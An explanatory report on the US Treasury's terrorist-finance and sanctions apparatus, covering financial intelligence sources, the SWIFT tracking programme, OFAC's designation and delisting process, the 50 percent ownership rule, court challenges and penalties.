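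Officials disagreed about whether OIA should compete with the CIA. Bodman promised that it would fill gaps rather than duplicate other agencies' work, according to *Treasury Unit to Consolidate Anti-Terrorist Financing Functions* (2004). Myers wanted it to compete directly. He thought OFAC's analysis was "formulaic" because its analysts wrote it to justify blocking a target. He wanted neutral assessments that could also support an arrest, a diplomatic approach or a decision to wait. He also complained that the administration had made no provision for OIA's analysts, so they would have to come from OFAC and FinCEN. Bodman planned to hire up to 15 people for TFI in its first months.

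The State Department and the Treasury quarreled partly over foreign aid. State coordinated the training that American agencies gave other governments in fighting terrorist finance, and the two departments disagreed over roles and procedures.

None of these rivals answered to Levey. Roth and colleagues thought that the National Security Council, the President's coordinating staff, should direct the work, and they advised against a terrorist-finance "czar" or specialised, stand-alone bodies. Myers agreed that the White House should chair the committee on terrorist finance, because the chair had to look neutral. Aufhauser, the Treasury's general counsel, had chaired it until November 2003. The commission staff thought the committee had worked well under him but credited the personalities involved more than its structure. TFI had much less power than a czar's office would have had, because its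 creation reorganised only the Treasury and gave it no authority over other departments.

### How much did the freezes achieve?

*Bush Administration Announces Creation of New Office*, the U.S. Treasury's announcement of TFI, reported 351 designations and about $200 million frozen or seized worldwide by then. Juan C. Zarate told senators in 2004 that raising and moving money had become "harder, costlier, and riskier" for al-Qaeda (*Statement of Juan C. Zarate*). His later memoir, *Treasury's War*, calls TFI "a permanent address" in the government, according to Banking Exchange.

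The 9/11 Commission staff agreed that al-Qaeda had less money, but they attributed this mostly to the capture or death of its fundraisers and to a Saudi crackdown after attacks inside the kingdom in 2003, and gave asset freezes little credit. Terrorists had evaded the freezes by simple methods, often within weeks. Governments had frozen little money after the first months, and Levey confirmed at his hearing that the total for the past year was much lower than in the two years before. Even with a perfect freeze, it would have been hard to stop a plot as cheap as the September 11 attacks, which cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000.

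Some of the early freezes also rested on weak evidence. Soon after the attacks, the United States froze the assets of al-Barakaat, a Somali money-transfer network, because intelligence reports connected it to bin Laden. The FBI then examined the network's records, with unusual help from the United Arab Emirates, and could not establish the link. After al-Barakaat's American branches sued, the government released most of the money frozen in the United States. OFAC maintained that the designation had met the legal standard. According to the commission staff, early mistakes like this made other countries less willing to freeze assets at America's request.

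The insiders' best evidence concerns tracking money more than freezing it. The Washington Institute's *Grading US Performance Against Terrorism Financing* notes that Treasury officials credited financial intelligence with helping to catch Hambali, who planned the 2002 Bali bombings. It also cites an intercepted letter from 2005 in which al-Qaeda's deputy leader asked a commander in Iraq for $100,000 because many of its lines of support had been cut. The letter shows that al-Qaeda was short of money, but arrests or the Saudi crackdown could explain the shortage just as well as sanctions. The commission staff similarly concluded that cutting off al-Qaeda's money completely was "essentially impossible", but that following it was a very effective way to find terrorists.

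Levey distrusted the Treasury's usual measures of success. He warned that counting designations or dollars frozen could reward officials for acting when waiting would have been wiser. Myers preferred to ask whether al-Qaeda was finding it harder to pay its bills, though only intelligence agencies could answer that.

Most of this criticism concerned terrorists, but TFI was also responsible for sanctions on governments, which have more property that the United States can reach. In 1999, OFAC found almost no property belonging to bin Laden, but US sanctions on the Taliban blocked more than $34 million in American banks, most of it belonging to Afghanistan's central bank and national airline. The sanctions also tied up $215 million in Afghan gold at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

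## How financial intelligence finds sanctions targets

The Taliban's money was easy to find because most of it was held openly in the names of Afghan state bodies. People who expect sanctions usually put their property in the names of relatives or front companies. Treasury analysts then have to work out who is behind an account before OFAC can list anyone, which they do by combining banks' reports, public registers, payment messages and secret intelligence.

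### What banks report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank that suspects a customer of crime or sanctions evasion must send FinCEN a suspicious activity report, generally within 30 days. Casinos, brokers, insurers and money-transfer firms have similar duties. The report gives names, account numbers and amounts, and explains in prose what looked wrong. The bank may not tell the customer about the report.

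A bank doesn't need proof of a crime to report suspicious activity. Common triggers are payments that make no sense for the customer's business and cash deposits split up to stay under a reporting threshold. In August 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 67,540 reports about suspected human smuggling. Money-transfer firms filed about 97% of them, and filed 59% of those partly because they could not verify any relationship between sender and recipient, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Banks and credit unions filed 3% of the reports, but these covered 61% of the money.

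FinCEN (2026) counted 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025*, by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2026), gives 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, just over half of them filed by banks and credit unions.

FinCEN also receives reports that don't depend on suspicion. In fiscal 2025 banks and other firms sent it 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, and Americans filed 1.8 million declarations of foreign accounts. Investigators can also search for accounts through FinCEN. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, it sends banks the names of people whom an agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or money laundering, and the banks check whether they hold accounts for them. FinCEN sent 6,883 names in fiscal 2025, and nearly 14,000 institutions returned 64,259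 matches.

FinCEN's annual review doesn't give the share of reports that anyone ever used. Officials ran 63.9 million searches of the data, but more than 61 million of these came through federal agencies' own connected systems, and a search need not lead to anything. The tax service's criminal investigators provide better evidence. In 88.6% of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025, the main suspect appeared in at least one report, yet only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. The first figure overstates the reports' usefulness, because anyone who runs a cash-heavy business will probably appear in the database. Reports seem to be more useful for filling in the finances of a known suspect than for finding a new one. They also matter less in terrorism cases. Of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations, 15.1% had a link to a suspicious activity or cash report, compared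 with 47.6% in its organised drug crime programme.

### Company registers, ship records and blockchains

A company register lists directors and, in some countries, owners. Ownership matters because, under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons own half or more of it, even if OFAC has never listed it. Britain publishes the names of people who control companies, while many offshore centres keep this information private. An owner can also pay someone else to appear as director. Analysts therefore look for indirect signs, such as several companies with the same director, address or founding date.

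Merchant ships are somewhat easier to follow. A large ship keeps one identification number for life, even when its owner changes its name and flag, and it carries a transponder that broadcasts its position. Crews carrying sanctioned oil often switch the transponder off or transmit a false position. Analysts can then compare the transponder data with satellite images and port records.

Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, usually show every transfer but identify the parties only by strings of characters called addresses. Tracing firms group addresses that one person appears to control. For instance, if a single transaction spends coins from several Bitcoin addresses, the same person probably holds the keys to all of them. The firms then follow the money until it reaches an exchange that knows its customers' names, though the exchange may refuse to help. Several EU governments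 complained that crypto firms based outside the EU do not answer police requests, according to the European Commission's *on the implementation of Directive (EU) 2019/1153* (2026).

### The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program

A suspicious activity report exists only if a bank noticed something. The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program lets the Treasury search ordinary payment messages from the SWIFT network, including those that no bank found odd. A search works as follows:

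1. The Treasury sends SWIFT a subpoena for certain types of message from certain regions. It issues the subpoena itself, without a judge, under IEEPA and the United Nations Participation Act. If SWIFT stores the data in the EU, the EU police agency Europol must first confirm that the request is narrow enough.
2. SWIFT delivers the messages in bulk. They contain the names, addresses and account numbers of senders and recipients, as Elsea and Murphy (2006), in *Treasury’s Terrorist Finance Program’s Access to Information*, explained to Congress. A payment message also gives the amount, the date and the banks involved.
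3. An analyst who wants to look someone up must already have information that links the person to terrorism or its financing. The system records this justification with the search.
4. SWIFT's representatives can watch searches as they happen and stop any that they doubt, according to U.S. Treasury Department testimony. They and an outside auditor also review the records afterwards.
5. The Treasury passes useful results to investigators as "leads". It must delete messages that no analyst has extracted within five years of receiving them.

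The government started the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program in secret within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and newspapers revealed it in June 2006. Finextra's *US government taps Swift data*, summarising the New York Times, reported that the CIA ran the programme under Treasury oversight and had obtained tens of thousands of records. *Statement of Under Secretary Stuart Levey on the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* defended it as a way to find terrorists. In *The Treasury Department’s Secret Monitoring of International Funds Transfers* (2006), the law professor Anita Ramasastry considered it probably legal, "at least in the United States".

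Europeans had more reason to object, because the data included their payments and they had no democratic control over the Treasury. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Publication of U.S./EU Exchange of Letters and Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Representations* (2007) set out promises to the EU about how analysts would handle the data. SWIFT still kept copies on American servers, where the Treasury could subpoena them. It stopped storing some of the data there at the end of 2009, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Fact Sheet* (2019), and the Treasury then needed European consent to obtain that data.

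The European Parliament used this leverage in February 2010 to vote down a temporary agreement. Its members particularly disliked bulk transfers, and in May they warned that any new deal must avoid them until the EU could process the data itself, according to EUbusiness' *Bulk data” transfers to the US against EU law, warn MEPs* (2010). The agreement that took effect on 1 August 2010 kept bulk transfers but added the Europol check. It also required an EU official inside the Treasury to monitor the searches, according to ARMA in Europe's *EU US sign SWIFT terror finance deal* (2010).

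The Treasury and its critics have never settled their argument about bulk data. The Treasury says that it does no data mining and that analysts never see most people's records. Its critics object to the copying itself, because a foreign government holds the payment records of people whom nobody suspects, and those people have to trust it to follow the rules. In 2013, after reports that the US National Security Agency was separately spying on SWIFT, the European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension, but it stayed in force. Greens/EFA's *NSA/SWIFT scandal* quotes one member saying that the reports made "a mockery" of the agreement.

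EU and US officials review the programme together every few years. The reviews give these figures:

| | January 2016 to November 2018 | December 2018 to November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per month | 1,115 | 828 |
| Total leads | 70,991 | More than 58,000 |

The European Commission's *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) attributes the fall in leads largely to the pandemic. Almost half of the leads in the later period went to Europol and EU governments. Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking* says some earlier leads contributed to investigations of attacks in Stockholm, Barcelona and Turku.

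These reviews are better evidence about safeguards than about results. The 2022 EU team of two Commission officials and representatives of two data protection authorities checked a random sample of searches and was broadly satisfied. The team wanted the Treasury to explain better why it needed each category of message, and to adopt written procedures for deleting data that analysts had extracted. But it relied heavily on what the Treasury and Europol told it about the programme's usefulness, and neither could always say how a case had ended, because national police forces often gave no feedback.

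In February 2026 the European Commission described the agreement as still in use. The last published figures are nearly five years old, though the two sides had planned another review for early 2024. One American safeguard has weakened. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board judged the programme well designed in 2020, but the Trump administration later removed three of its members, according to a question in the European Parliament's *Consequences of the Trump administration for data protection and privacy*.

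The European Commission now wants an EU search system by 2030. It would cover crypto transfers, online payments and, unlike the 2010 agreement, transfers within the euro payments area. The Commission first suggested a European system in 2011, partly to reduce the amount of personal data going abroad. Its *ProtectEU* (2026) presents the new version mainly as a way to track more kinds of payment.

### Classified intelligence and OIA's output

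Bank records show that money moved, but often not why. Intercepted messages, informants and foreign spy agencies can supply the reason. OIA, the Treasury's intelligence office, brings this material together with financial records. It publishes intelligence information reports, which pass on raw information, and finished analyses, which weigh the evidence and reach a judgement. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* counts both:

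| Fiscal year | Intelligence information reports | Finished analyses | Staff of all TFI (full-time equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 317 | 321 | 559 |
| 2022 | 584 | 727 | 594 |
| 2023 | 762 | 738 | 590 |
| 2024 | 929 | 740 | 690 |
| 2025 | 931 | 911 | 708 |

OIA's output nearly tripled in four years, while TFI's staff grew by 27%. OIA may have become more productive, or it may be writing shorter pieces and passing on information it would once have left in its files. The Treasury sets no target for these numbers and doesn't publish how many of the reports were right, how many officials read them or how many led to a sanction. Levey's old warning about counting designations applies here too, since an office could raise its count by splitting one long analysis into three.

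### From one flagged payment to a network

The following invented case resembles Iran's "shadow banking", in which front companies abroad hold and move foreign currency for Iranians who cannot openly use the dollar system. FinCEN found about $9 billion of suspected shadow-banking flows in banks' reports on 2024 transactions, according to Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity*.

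1. **A suspicious activity report.** A New York bank notices that a Hong Kong company founded eight months ago has sent $14 million, in round sums, to a trading firm in Dubai. It asks for paperwork and receives one vague invoice for petrochemicals. Its report gives FinCEN two company names, their account numbers and the invoice, but nothing about Iran.
2. **Other banks' reports.** An analyst searches for the Dubai firm and finds that two more banks have reported payments to it, from four other Hong Kong companies. None of the three banks could have seen all five.
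3. **Company registers.** Four of the Hong Kong companies have the same director and the same address. The Dubai firm's register does not publish its owners.
4. **Ship records.** The invoice names a tanker. It has had three names in two years, and its transponder went silent in the Gulf for five days before it delivered a cargo to China. The cargo may have been Iranian.
5. **Blockchain tracing.** The Dubai firm also takes payment in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. The analyst follows its coins to an exchange, which identifies the account holder as a money changer in Tehran.
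6. **Classified intelligence.** In an intercepted message, the money changer tells the Hong Kong director which suppliers to pay for the Qods Force. The analysts now know who gives the orders and who benefits.

The Treasury could not have searched SWIFT's messages at the start of this case, because evading oil sanctions isn't terrorism. The link to the Qods Force, which the United States lists as a terrorist group, might justify a search at the end. Officials would still have to assemble an evidence file for legal review before OFAC could list anyone.

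Several of these clues also have innocent explanations. Company-formation agents register thousands of unrelated businesses at one address, and transponders can break. The case depends heavily on the intercept, and analysts often don't have one.

### False alarms and missing owners

Banks have good reason to report too much. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties for breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, while a bank that files a needless report loses only the time it took to write. Banks must also file some needless reports. Selling cannabis is legal in many states but remains a federal crime, so FinCEN expects banks to file reports even on cannabis businesses that behave normally. About 80% of cannabis reports identify no other suspicious activity, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules*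 (2025). That figure is weak evidence about reports in general, but it shows how a total in the millions can include many that nobody expects to be useful.

False matches are a separate problem, and they are hard to avoid when few payments involve a front company. Suppose that 100 of every million payments do, and that a bank's software catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The software will produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will be right. Names make this worse because many people share common ones, and banks can spell the same Arabic, Russian or Chinese name in several ways in the Latin alphabet. If the bank loosens its matching to catch more spellings, it flags more innocent people.

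Investigators may also be too slow or too few to use the data they collect. EU police and financial intelligence units told the European Commission that they lack the capacity to process large volumes of financial data. Europol waited an average of 50 days for responses to its requests for such data, which gives account holders ample time to move their money.

The United States briefly tried to fill the largest gap in its own records, which is who owns American companies. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies had to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. Reporting began in January 2024, though lawsuits repeatedly interrupted it. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report. The Treasury says the change shifts attention to "higher-risk foreign entities"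 and spares American businesses an unnecessary burden.

The Treasury's concern about the burden is reasonable, since the law covered tens of millions of ordinary firms and a criminal could have lied on the form. But a foreigner under sanctions can own an American company, and most states don't ask for owners' names when someone registers one. Banks still ask many corporate customers who owns them, but keep the answers in their own files. If the Dubai firm in the invented case had moved its money into a Delaware company and bought a building with it, FinCEN would have had no central ownership record to search.

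## How OFAC designates a target

After analysts trace a network like the invented one in Dubai, sanctions investigators in OFAC's Office of Global Targeting build the case for listing it. According to GAO, OFAC's three other offices write regulations and licences, enforce them, and manage staff and budgets.

### From nomination to signature

Other agencies also look for targets. A Homeland Security team, for example, pursues human rights abusers and corrupt foreign officials. Which cases go forward then depends on US policy. *TFI's Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements* (2024), an audit by the Treasury Office of Inspector General, describes how officials make that choice. OFAC officials meet Treasury leaders often to review possible targets, and they discuss them with other agencies at meetings hosted by the National Security Council's staff. They ask whether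 a designation would serve the policy and what unintended harm it might do. OFAC summarises each case in a "target matrix", which rates the likely impact as low, moderate or high.

The investigator must then find "reason to believe" that the target meets a criterion in an executive order or statute, a far lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The criteria can concern conduct, such as launching cyberattacks, or status, such as holding office in a certain government or being a close relative of a blocked person. Most programmes also cover anyone who supports a blocked person, acts for one, or belongs to one. The invented Dubai firm could qualify on these grounds because it moved money for the Qods Force.

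The investigator sets out the case in an evidentiary memorandum and attaches the supporting documents as exhibits, which can include bank reports, company records, news articles and classified intelligence. OIA, the Treasury's intelligence office, coordinates with the spy agencies to protect their secrets. The memorandum has to satisfy the officials who review it, and government lawyers rely on it if the target sues.

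The package then passes through several reviews:

1. The investigator's superiors in the Office of Global Targeting check it, followed by OFAC's own lawyers.
2. The Justice Department reviews it for legal weaknesses, and the State Department is usually consulted at the same stage. Other agencies may comment.
3. OFAC and State may warn friendly governments shortly before the announcement.
4. OFAC's director approves the memorandum and signs a second document that blocks the target's property. In some cases the Treasury Secretary gives the final approval.
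5. OFAC adds the name to the SDN list, and the Treasury issues a press release. A notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, follows.

The auditors examined 81 decisions from 2017 and 2018. OFAC designated the target in 44 of them and did not in 25. The other 12 concerned requests for removal. Investigators therefore do a lot of work on people OFAC never lists.

OFAC followed its procedure better than it documented it. Eight of the 44 memoranda lacked a section chief's signature, and 14 of the electronic case files lacked the signed blocking document. One file stayed open for nearly four years after the designation. OFAC explained that officials short of time had sometimes given approval orally or by email. The auditors found no sign that any designation had gone ahead without approval, but warned that incomplete files could cause trouble if a court demanded them.

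The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OFAC's Iran Sanctions Program Processes Comply with Requirements* (2018) is reassuring about the chain of approval, but the auditors did not set out to test whether the evidence was right. The audit also predates the many Russian designations after 2022. It reports that OFAC put its procedures in writing only in December 2017, two years after an earlier audit recommended doing so.

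### What the public sees

On 23 November 2026 OFAC listed a group of Iranian money changers and foreign trading companies as part of a campaign against Iran's shadow banking. The notice, OFAC's *Iran-related Designations* (2026), includes this entry for a company in Dubai:

| Part of the entry | Dexterous Global DMCC | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The English name, the Arabic name and an alias, Zana International DMCC | Catches payments under another name or spelling |
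| Addresses | Two in Dubai | Separates the firm from others with similar names |
| Founding date and official numbers | 3 March 2020; a licence number and a registration number | Confirms or rules out a match |
| Programme tag | IRAN-EO13902 | Shows which executive order OFAC used |
| Secondary sanctions warning | Section 2 of the same order | Warns foreign banks that dealing with the firm could cost them their US accounts |

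Entries for people give dates and places of birth, nationality and, usually, an identity number. Each of the eight people in the notice has a "Linked To" label naming one of three Iranian companies.

The accusation against a target appears in a press release, not in the list entry. The Federal Register notice cites the legal criterion, often in a single line. In a May 2026 notice, for example, OFAC (2026) said it had designated Costin Shipping, a year-old Hong Kong company, for operating in Iran's petroleum sector. The notice misdated the executive order it cited by almost ten years. The government keeps the evidentiary memorandum in its files.

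OFAC publishes the list in formats that banks can load straight into their screening software. When the software flags a customer or payment, an employee checks the other details in the entry before deciding whether the match is real. If it is, the bank freezes the property and must report it to OFAC every September while it stays frozen.

Someone who merely shares a name with a listed person has no listing to challenge. OFAC suggests showing the bank an identity document and a screenshot of the list entry. If the bank has already frozen the money, the owner must apply to OFAC for a licence to release it.

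### The 50 percent rule

If OFAC blocked only the companies it named, a blocked person could easily evade sanctions by trading through others. In guidance of 14 February 2008, OFAC therefore presumed that a blocked person has an interest in the property of any company in which that person holds at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. Such a company is blocked automatically, without a memorandum or signature. Banks and businesses have to discover the ownership for themselves.

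OFAC at first assessed each blocked owner's stake separately. According to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*, it informally advised that a company was not blocked if several blocked people together owned more than half of it but each owned less than 50 percent. On 13 August 2014, five months after the first sanctions over Crimea, OFAC reversed this position in its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), and it now adds the stakes together. In OFAC's own example, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership*, two blocked people each own 25 percent of a company, so the company is blocked.

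Chains of companies need more care. Suppose two blocked people own 30 and 25 percent of a company called Alpha, Alpha owns 60 percent of Beta, and Beta owns 50 percent of Gamma. People who are not on the sanctions list own the remaining shares. The second column of the table shows what happens if the blocked person with 25 percent sells 6 percent of Alpha to someone not on the list.

| | Blocked owners hold 30% + 25% of Alpha | Blocked owners hold 30% + 19% of Alpha |
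|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 55% counts: blocked | 49% counts: free |
| Beta | Alpha's 60% counts: blocked | Nothing counts: free |
| Gamma | Beta's 50% counts: blocked | Nothing counts: free |
| The two owners' real economic share of Gamma | 16.5% | 14.7% |

The calculation starts at the top of the ownership chain and goes one company at a time. If a company is blocked, its whole stake in the next company counts. If it is not blocked, none of its stake counts, even if blocked shareholders own part of it, as Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains. This is why Gamma goes from blocked to not blocked in the example, although the two owners' real interest in it barely changes.

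If an American bank froze a company's money while blocked owners held 55 percent of the company, the money stays frozen even after they sell down to 49 percent, unless OFAC licenses its release or removes the owners from the list. JD Supra's *OFAC Issues New Guidance Regarding Status of Entities* adds that the same 50 percent test applies to sectoral sanctions, so a listed Russian bank's subsidiaries face the same limits on new debt as their parent.

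Mondaq's *OFAC Revises SDN Ownership Guidance* points out that the rule covers ownership but not control. A company is not automatically blocked if a blocked person holds 45 percent of it and appoints the whole board. OFAC can still designate the company by name, because many programmes let it list companies that a blocked person controls. Even if a company is not blocked, an American firm may not sign a contract with its chief executive if he or she is.

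OFAC's choice to base the rule on ownership rather than control makes it easier to apply, since a bank can add up percentages but would have to guess who controls a company. Sanctioned owners can also work out exactly how many shares they need to give away to avoid the rule. They can transfer those shares to a cousin or an employee, and an American bank may have no way of knowing that the new holder is acting for them. The Commerce Department later wrote a similar ownership rule for its Entity List.

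### Petitions for removal

A listed person can ask OFAC to reconsider. They can argue that the designation was a mistake or that the circumstances behind it have changed, according to the National Law Review, which suggests supporting the petition with company records, audited accounts, contracts and sworn statements. For example, a businessman might show that he has sold his shares in a blocked company. OFAC (2026) described a new web portal for these requests in January 2026. OFAC must answer in writing, and an unsuccessful petitioner can reapply any number of times, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia has noted.

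OFAC says it removes "numerous" listings each year after a thorough review, but gives no success rate for petitions. The largest removals have followed changes in policy. In January 2016 OFAC took more than 400 names off its lists under the nuclear deal with Iran, and in 2025 it removed 518 when the United States lifted its broad sanctions on Syria. It also removes outdated entries and those of people who have died, as in its 2026 review of the list.

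The sanctions lawyer Ferrari (2024) writes that some petitioners have waited as long as two years for a decision. A petitioner's assets usually stay frozen during the wait.

### Judicial review and secret evidence

A listed person can also sue. Judges apply the "arbitrary and capricious" standard from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. They ask whether OFAC considered the relevant evidence and explained its decision rationally. They do not decide for themselves whether the target did what OFAC alleges, so OFAC can win even if the judge would have weighed the evidence differently.

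The evidence does not have to meet trial standards either. In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington let the Treasury rely on intelligence and hearsay to block an American charity. IEEPA also allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge alone. The target may receive a redacted memorandum and then has to rebut accusations it can only partly read.

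Courts have set some limits on how OFAC designates targets. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that OFAC had violated the due-process rights of Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, by failing to give it adequate notice of the reasons for its listing and by not trying to reduce the unfairness of using secret evidence. OFAC could, for instance, have written an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. But the judges left the designation in place because they concluded that these failures had not affected the result.

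### The Tornado Cash case

OFAC suffered a much clearer defeat over Tornado Cash, which it listed in August 2022. Tornado Cash is software on the Ethereum blockchain that pools many users' coins so that outsiders cannot match withdrawals with deposits. The Treasury said North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. Law-abiding users also wanted this privacy, because anyone can look up every payment from a known Ethereum address.

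The service runs on "smart contracts", programs on the blockchain that execute automatically. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or delete the most important ones. Six users sued, arguing that IEEPA lets a president block only "property" in which a foreigner has an interest, and that nobody owned these programs.

On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit appeals court agreed, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The judges reasoned that an owner of property can normally exclude others from it, but nobody could exclude anyone from the unchangeable programs. North Korea's hackers could keep using them whatever OFAC did. The judges accepted that this left a gap in the law but said Congress would have to fill it.

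The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025, described the removal as discretionary, and argued that the lawsuit no longer mattered. A district judge in Texas disagreed, and in April declared the designation unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. In August 2025 a New York jury still convicted Roman Storm, one of the service's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on whether he had conspired to violate sanctions.

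The users won because they challenged the meaning of a word in the statute. Judges decide such questions themselves, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court had told them to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Courts still defer to OFAC when an ordinary target says it has the facts wrong. The ruling is also narrow, because OFAC can still list the people who run a crypto service, the companies they own and the wallets they control.

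### The argument over due process

Critics object that OFAC punishes people before hearing them. A target usually learns of the case from the announcement, when its bank account is already frozen, and then has to pay lawyers to answer evidence that may be secret. Paying them can require OFAC's permission. *Due Process Boundaries of U.S. Economic Sanctions* (Allen, 2024) argues that the breadth of the programme and its lack of transparency raise human rights concerns. American courts generally hold that foreigners with no property or presence in the United States cannot claim constitutional due process.

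The government replies that blocking is a preventive measure that OFAC can reverse, and that the owner keeps title to the property. Advance notice would let a target empty its accounts, and revealing intelligence could expose the people who supplied it. OFAC also says that sanctions are meant to change behaviour, and it includes such a change among the reasons for removing someone from the sanctions list.

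The government has a strong case for freezing accounts without warning, because money can leave a bank within minutes. That reason no longer applies once the account is frozen, so it can't justify making the target wait two years for an answer. The need for secrecy is harder for outsiders to judge, because only officials and a few judges see how much the hidden evidence adds. The Treasury sanctioned al-Barakaat over an alleged link to bin Laden that the FBI could not confirm, which shows that intelligence can implicate the wrong people.

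A newer complaint is that some targets get off the list too easily. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sanctioned Antal Rogán, a senior Hungarian minister, for corruption. The Trump administration removed him in April. Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Sanctions Delistings Increasingly Lacking Transparency, Former Official Says* (2025) quotes a critic who said Rogán's conduct had not changed. In the same article Gudzowska, a former OFAC official, recalled that under President Obama several agencies usually discussed removals and senior leaders were rarely involved, although prominent targets could always hire lobbyists. OFAC's claim that removal depends on a careful review of the evidence is harder to believe if a political friend can leave the list within three months.

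### How OFAC punishes violations

Civil liability for sanctions violations is strict, so even an innocent mistake can bring a fine. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations and can reach 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

OFAC calculates civil fines under guidelines that it first issued in 2008 and made final in 2009, as OFAC's *Amendment of Applicable Schedule Amount* (2022) recounts. For most programmes, the maximum for each violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. OFAC then asks two questions to set a starting figure: whether the violation was "egregious", which depends largely on recklessness, awareness and harm to the sanctions programme, and whether the violator reported it voluntarily. A single forbidden payment of $60,000 would produce these starting figures:

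| | Violator reported it | Violator did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $30,000 (half the payment) | $100,000 (set by a schedule of price bands) |
| Egregious | $188,850 (half the maximum) | $377,700 (the maximum) |

OFAC says that a company that reports its own violation may have its fine cut by 50 percent. In an ordinary case like this one the cut is 70 percent, because the fine without a report is the payment rounded up according to a schedule, while the fine with a report is half the payment's actual value. OFAC can then raise or lower the fine, and it gives credit for a good compliance programme, cooperation and fixing whatever went wrong. Each payment counts as a separate violation, so a company that makes a hundred of them can owe a hundred fines. OFAC generally has ten years to bring a case.

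OFAC ends many cases without a fine, by closing the matter, sending a warning letter or publishing a finding that a violation occurred. *The State of OFAC Sanctions Enforcement in 2025-26* (Carey, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 public enforcement actions in 2025, worth $266 million. One penalty, against the venture capital firm GVA Capital, made up $215 million of that, and the other 13 averaged about $4 million. Annual totals depend so heavily on one or two cases that they are a poor measure of how strict OFAC has become.

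GVA Capital managed an investment for the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov and kept dealing with his representative after OFAC listed him in April 2018. Like IPI Partners, a private equity firm that OFAC penalised in a similar case, it had obtained a legal opinion that no sanctioned person owned its immediate client. OFAC rejected both opinions and told companies to look past "legal formalities" to economic reality. Even when a company falls below the 50 percent rule's threshold on paper, OFAC can therefore still conclude that a particular asset really belongs to a blocked person.

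OFAC's enforcement now extends to businesses with little foreign trade. In February 2026 IMG Academy, a sports school in Florida, agreed to pay $1.7 million because sanctioned people tied to a Mexican cartel had paid tuition through third parties. OFAC also penalizes individuals, one of whom settled for $1,427,230 in September 2026 in a case that OFAC classed as egregious and not self-reported, according to its *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026).

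That month OFAC also combined the nearly identical penalties sections from each sanctions programme into a single set of Sanctions Penalties Regulations, as *OFAC Consolidates Sanctions Penalties Rules, Amends Syria Terrorism List Regulations* (2026) reports. A follow-up rule, which took effect on 30 September, deleted more than 100 duplicate sections, according to *OFAC Overhauls Sanctions Rules, Expands Cuba and Iran Measures* (2026).

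The consolidation did not change the fines or the standards for imposing them. Mr. Sanctions' *Burning Question* (2026), an AI-written explanation on a compliance blog, describes the procedure. OFAC sends a notice of the proposed penalty and allows 30 days for a reply. If it still finds a violation, it can issue the penalty, which the accused can then challenge only in a federal district court. Cuba cases fall under the older Trading with the Enemy Act, which has a lower maximum penalty of $111,308 and gives the accused a hearing before an administrative law judge first.

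## Pressing foreign banks to leave Iran, 2006 to 2026

In 2006 a bank in Frankfurt or Tokyo could lend to Iranian customers in euros or yen without breaking US law. The United States had little trade with Iran left to prohibit, because President Clinton had banned nearly all American business with the country in 1995. President Bush said in December 2004 that "we've sanctioned ourselves out of influence with Iran". Stuart Levey, the first head of TFI, set out to persuade foreign banks to give up business that was legal for them.

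### How the bank visits worked

Levey got the idea of pressing foreign banks to leave Iran on a trip to Bahrain early in 2006, when he read in a local newspaper that a large Swiss bank was ending its business there, though no law required it to. He thought other banks might do the same if they knew more about their Iranian customers. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice supported the plan, and in September 2006 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson made the case to other finance ministers in Singapore.

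Levey or a colleague met banks' senior executives in person and showed them evidence drawn from intelligence that the government had cleared for release. Iranian banks, for example, had asked foreign banks to leave Iranian banks' names off payment messages so that screening software in New York would not flag the payments. Iran's weapons programmes had also bought parts through front companies with harmless names. The officials argued that if Iranian customers disguised themselves like this, a bank could not be sure that its loan for factory equipment wasn't paying for missile parts.

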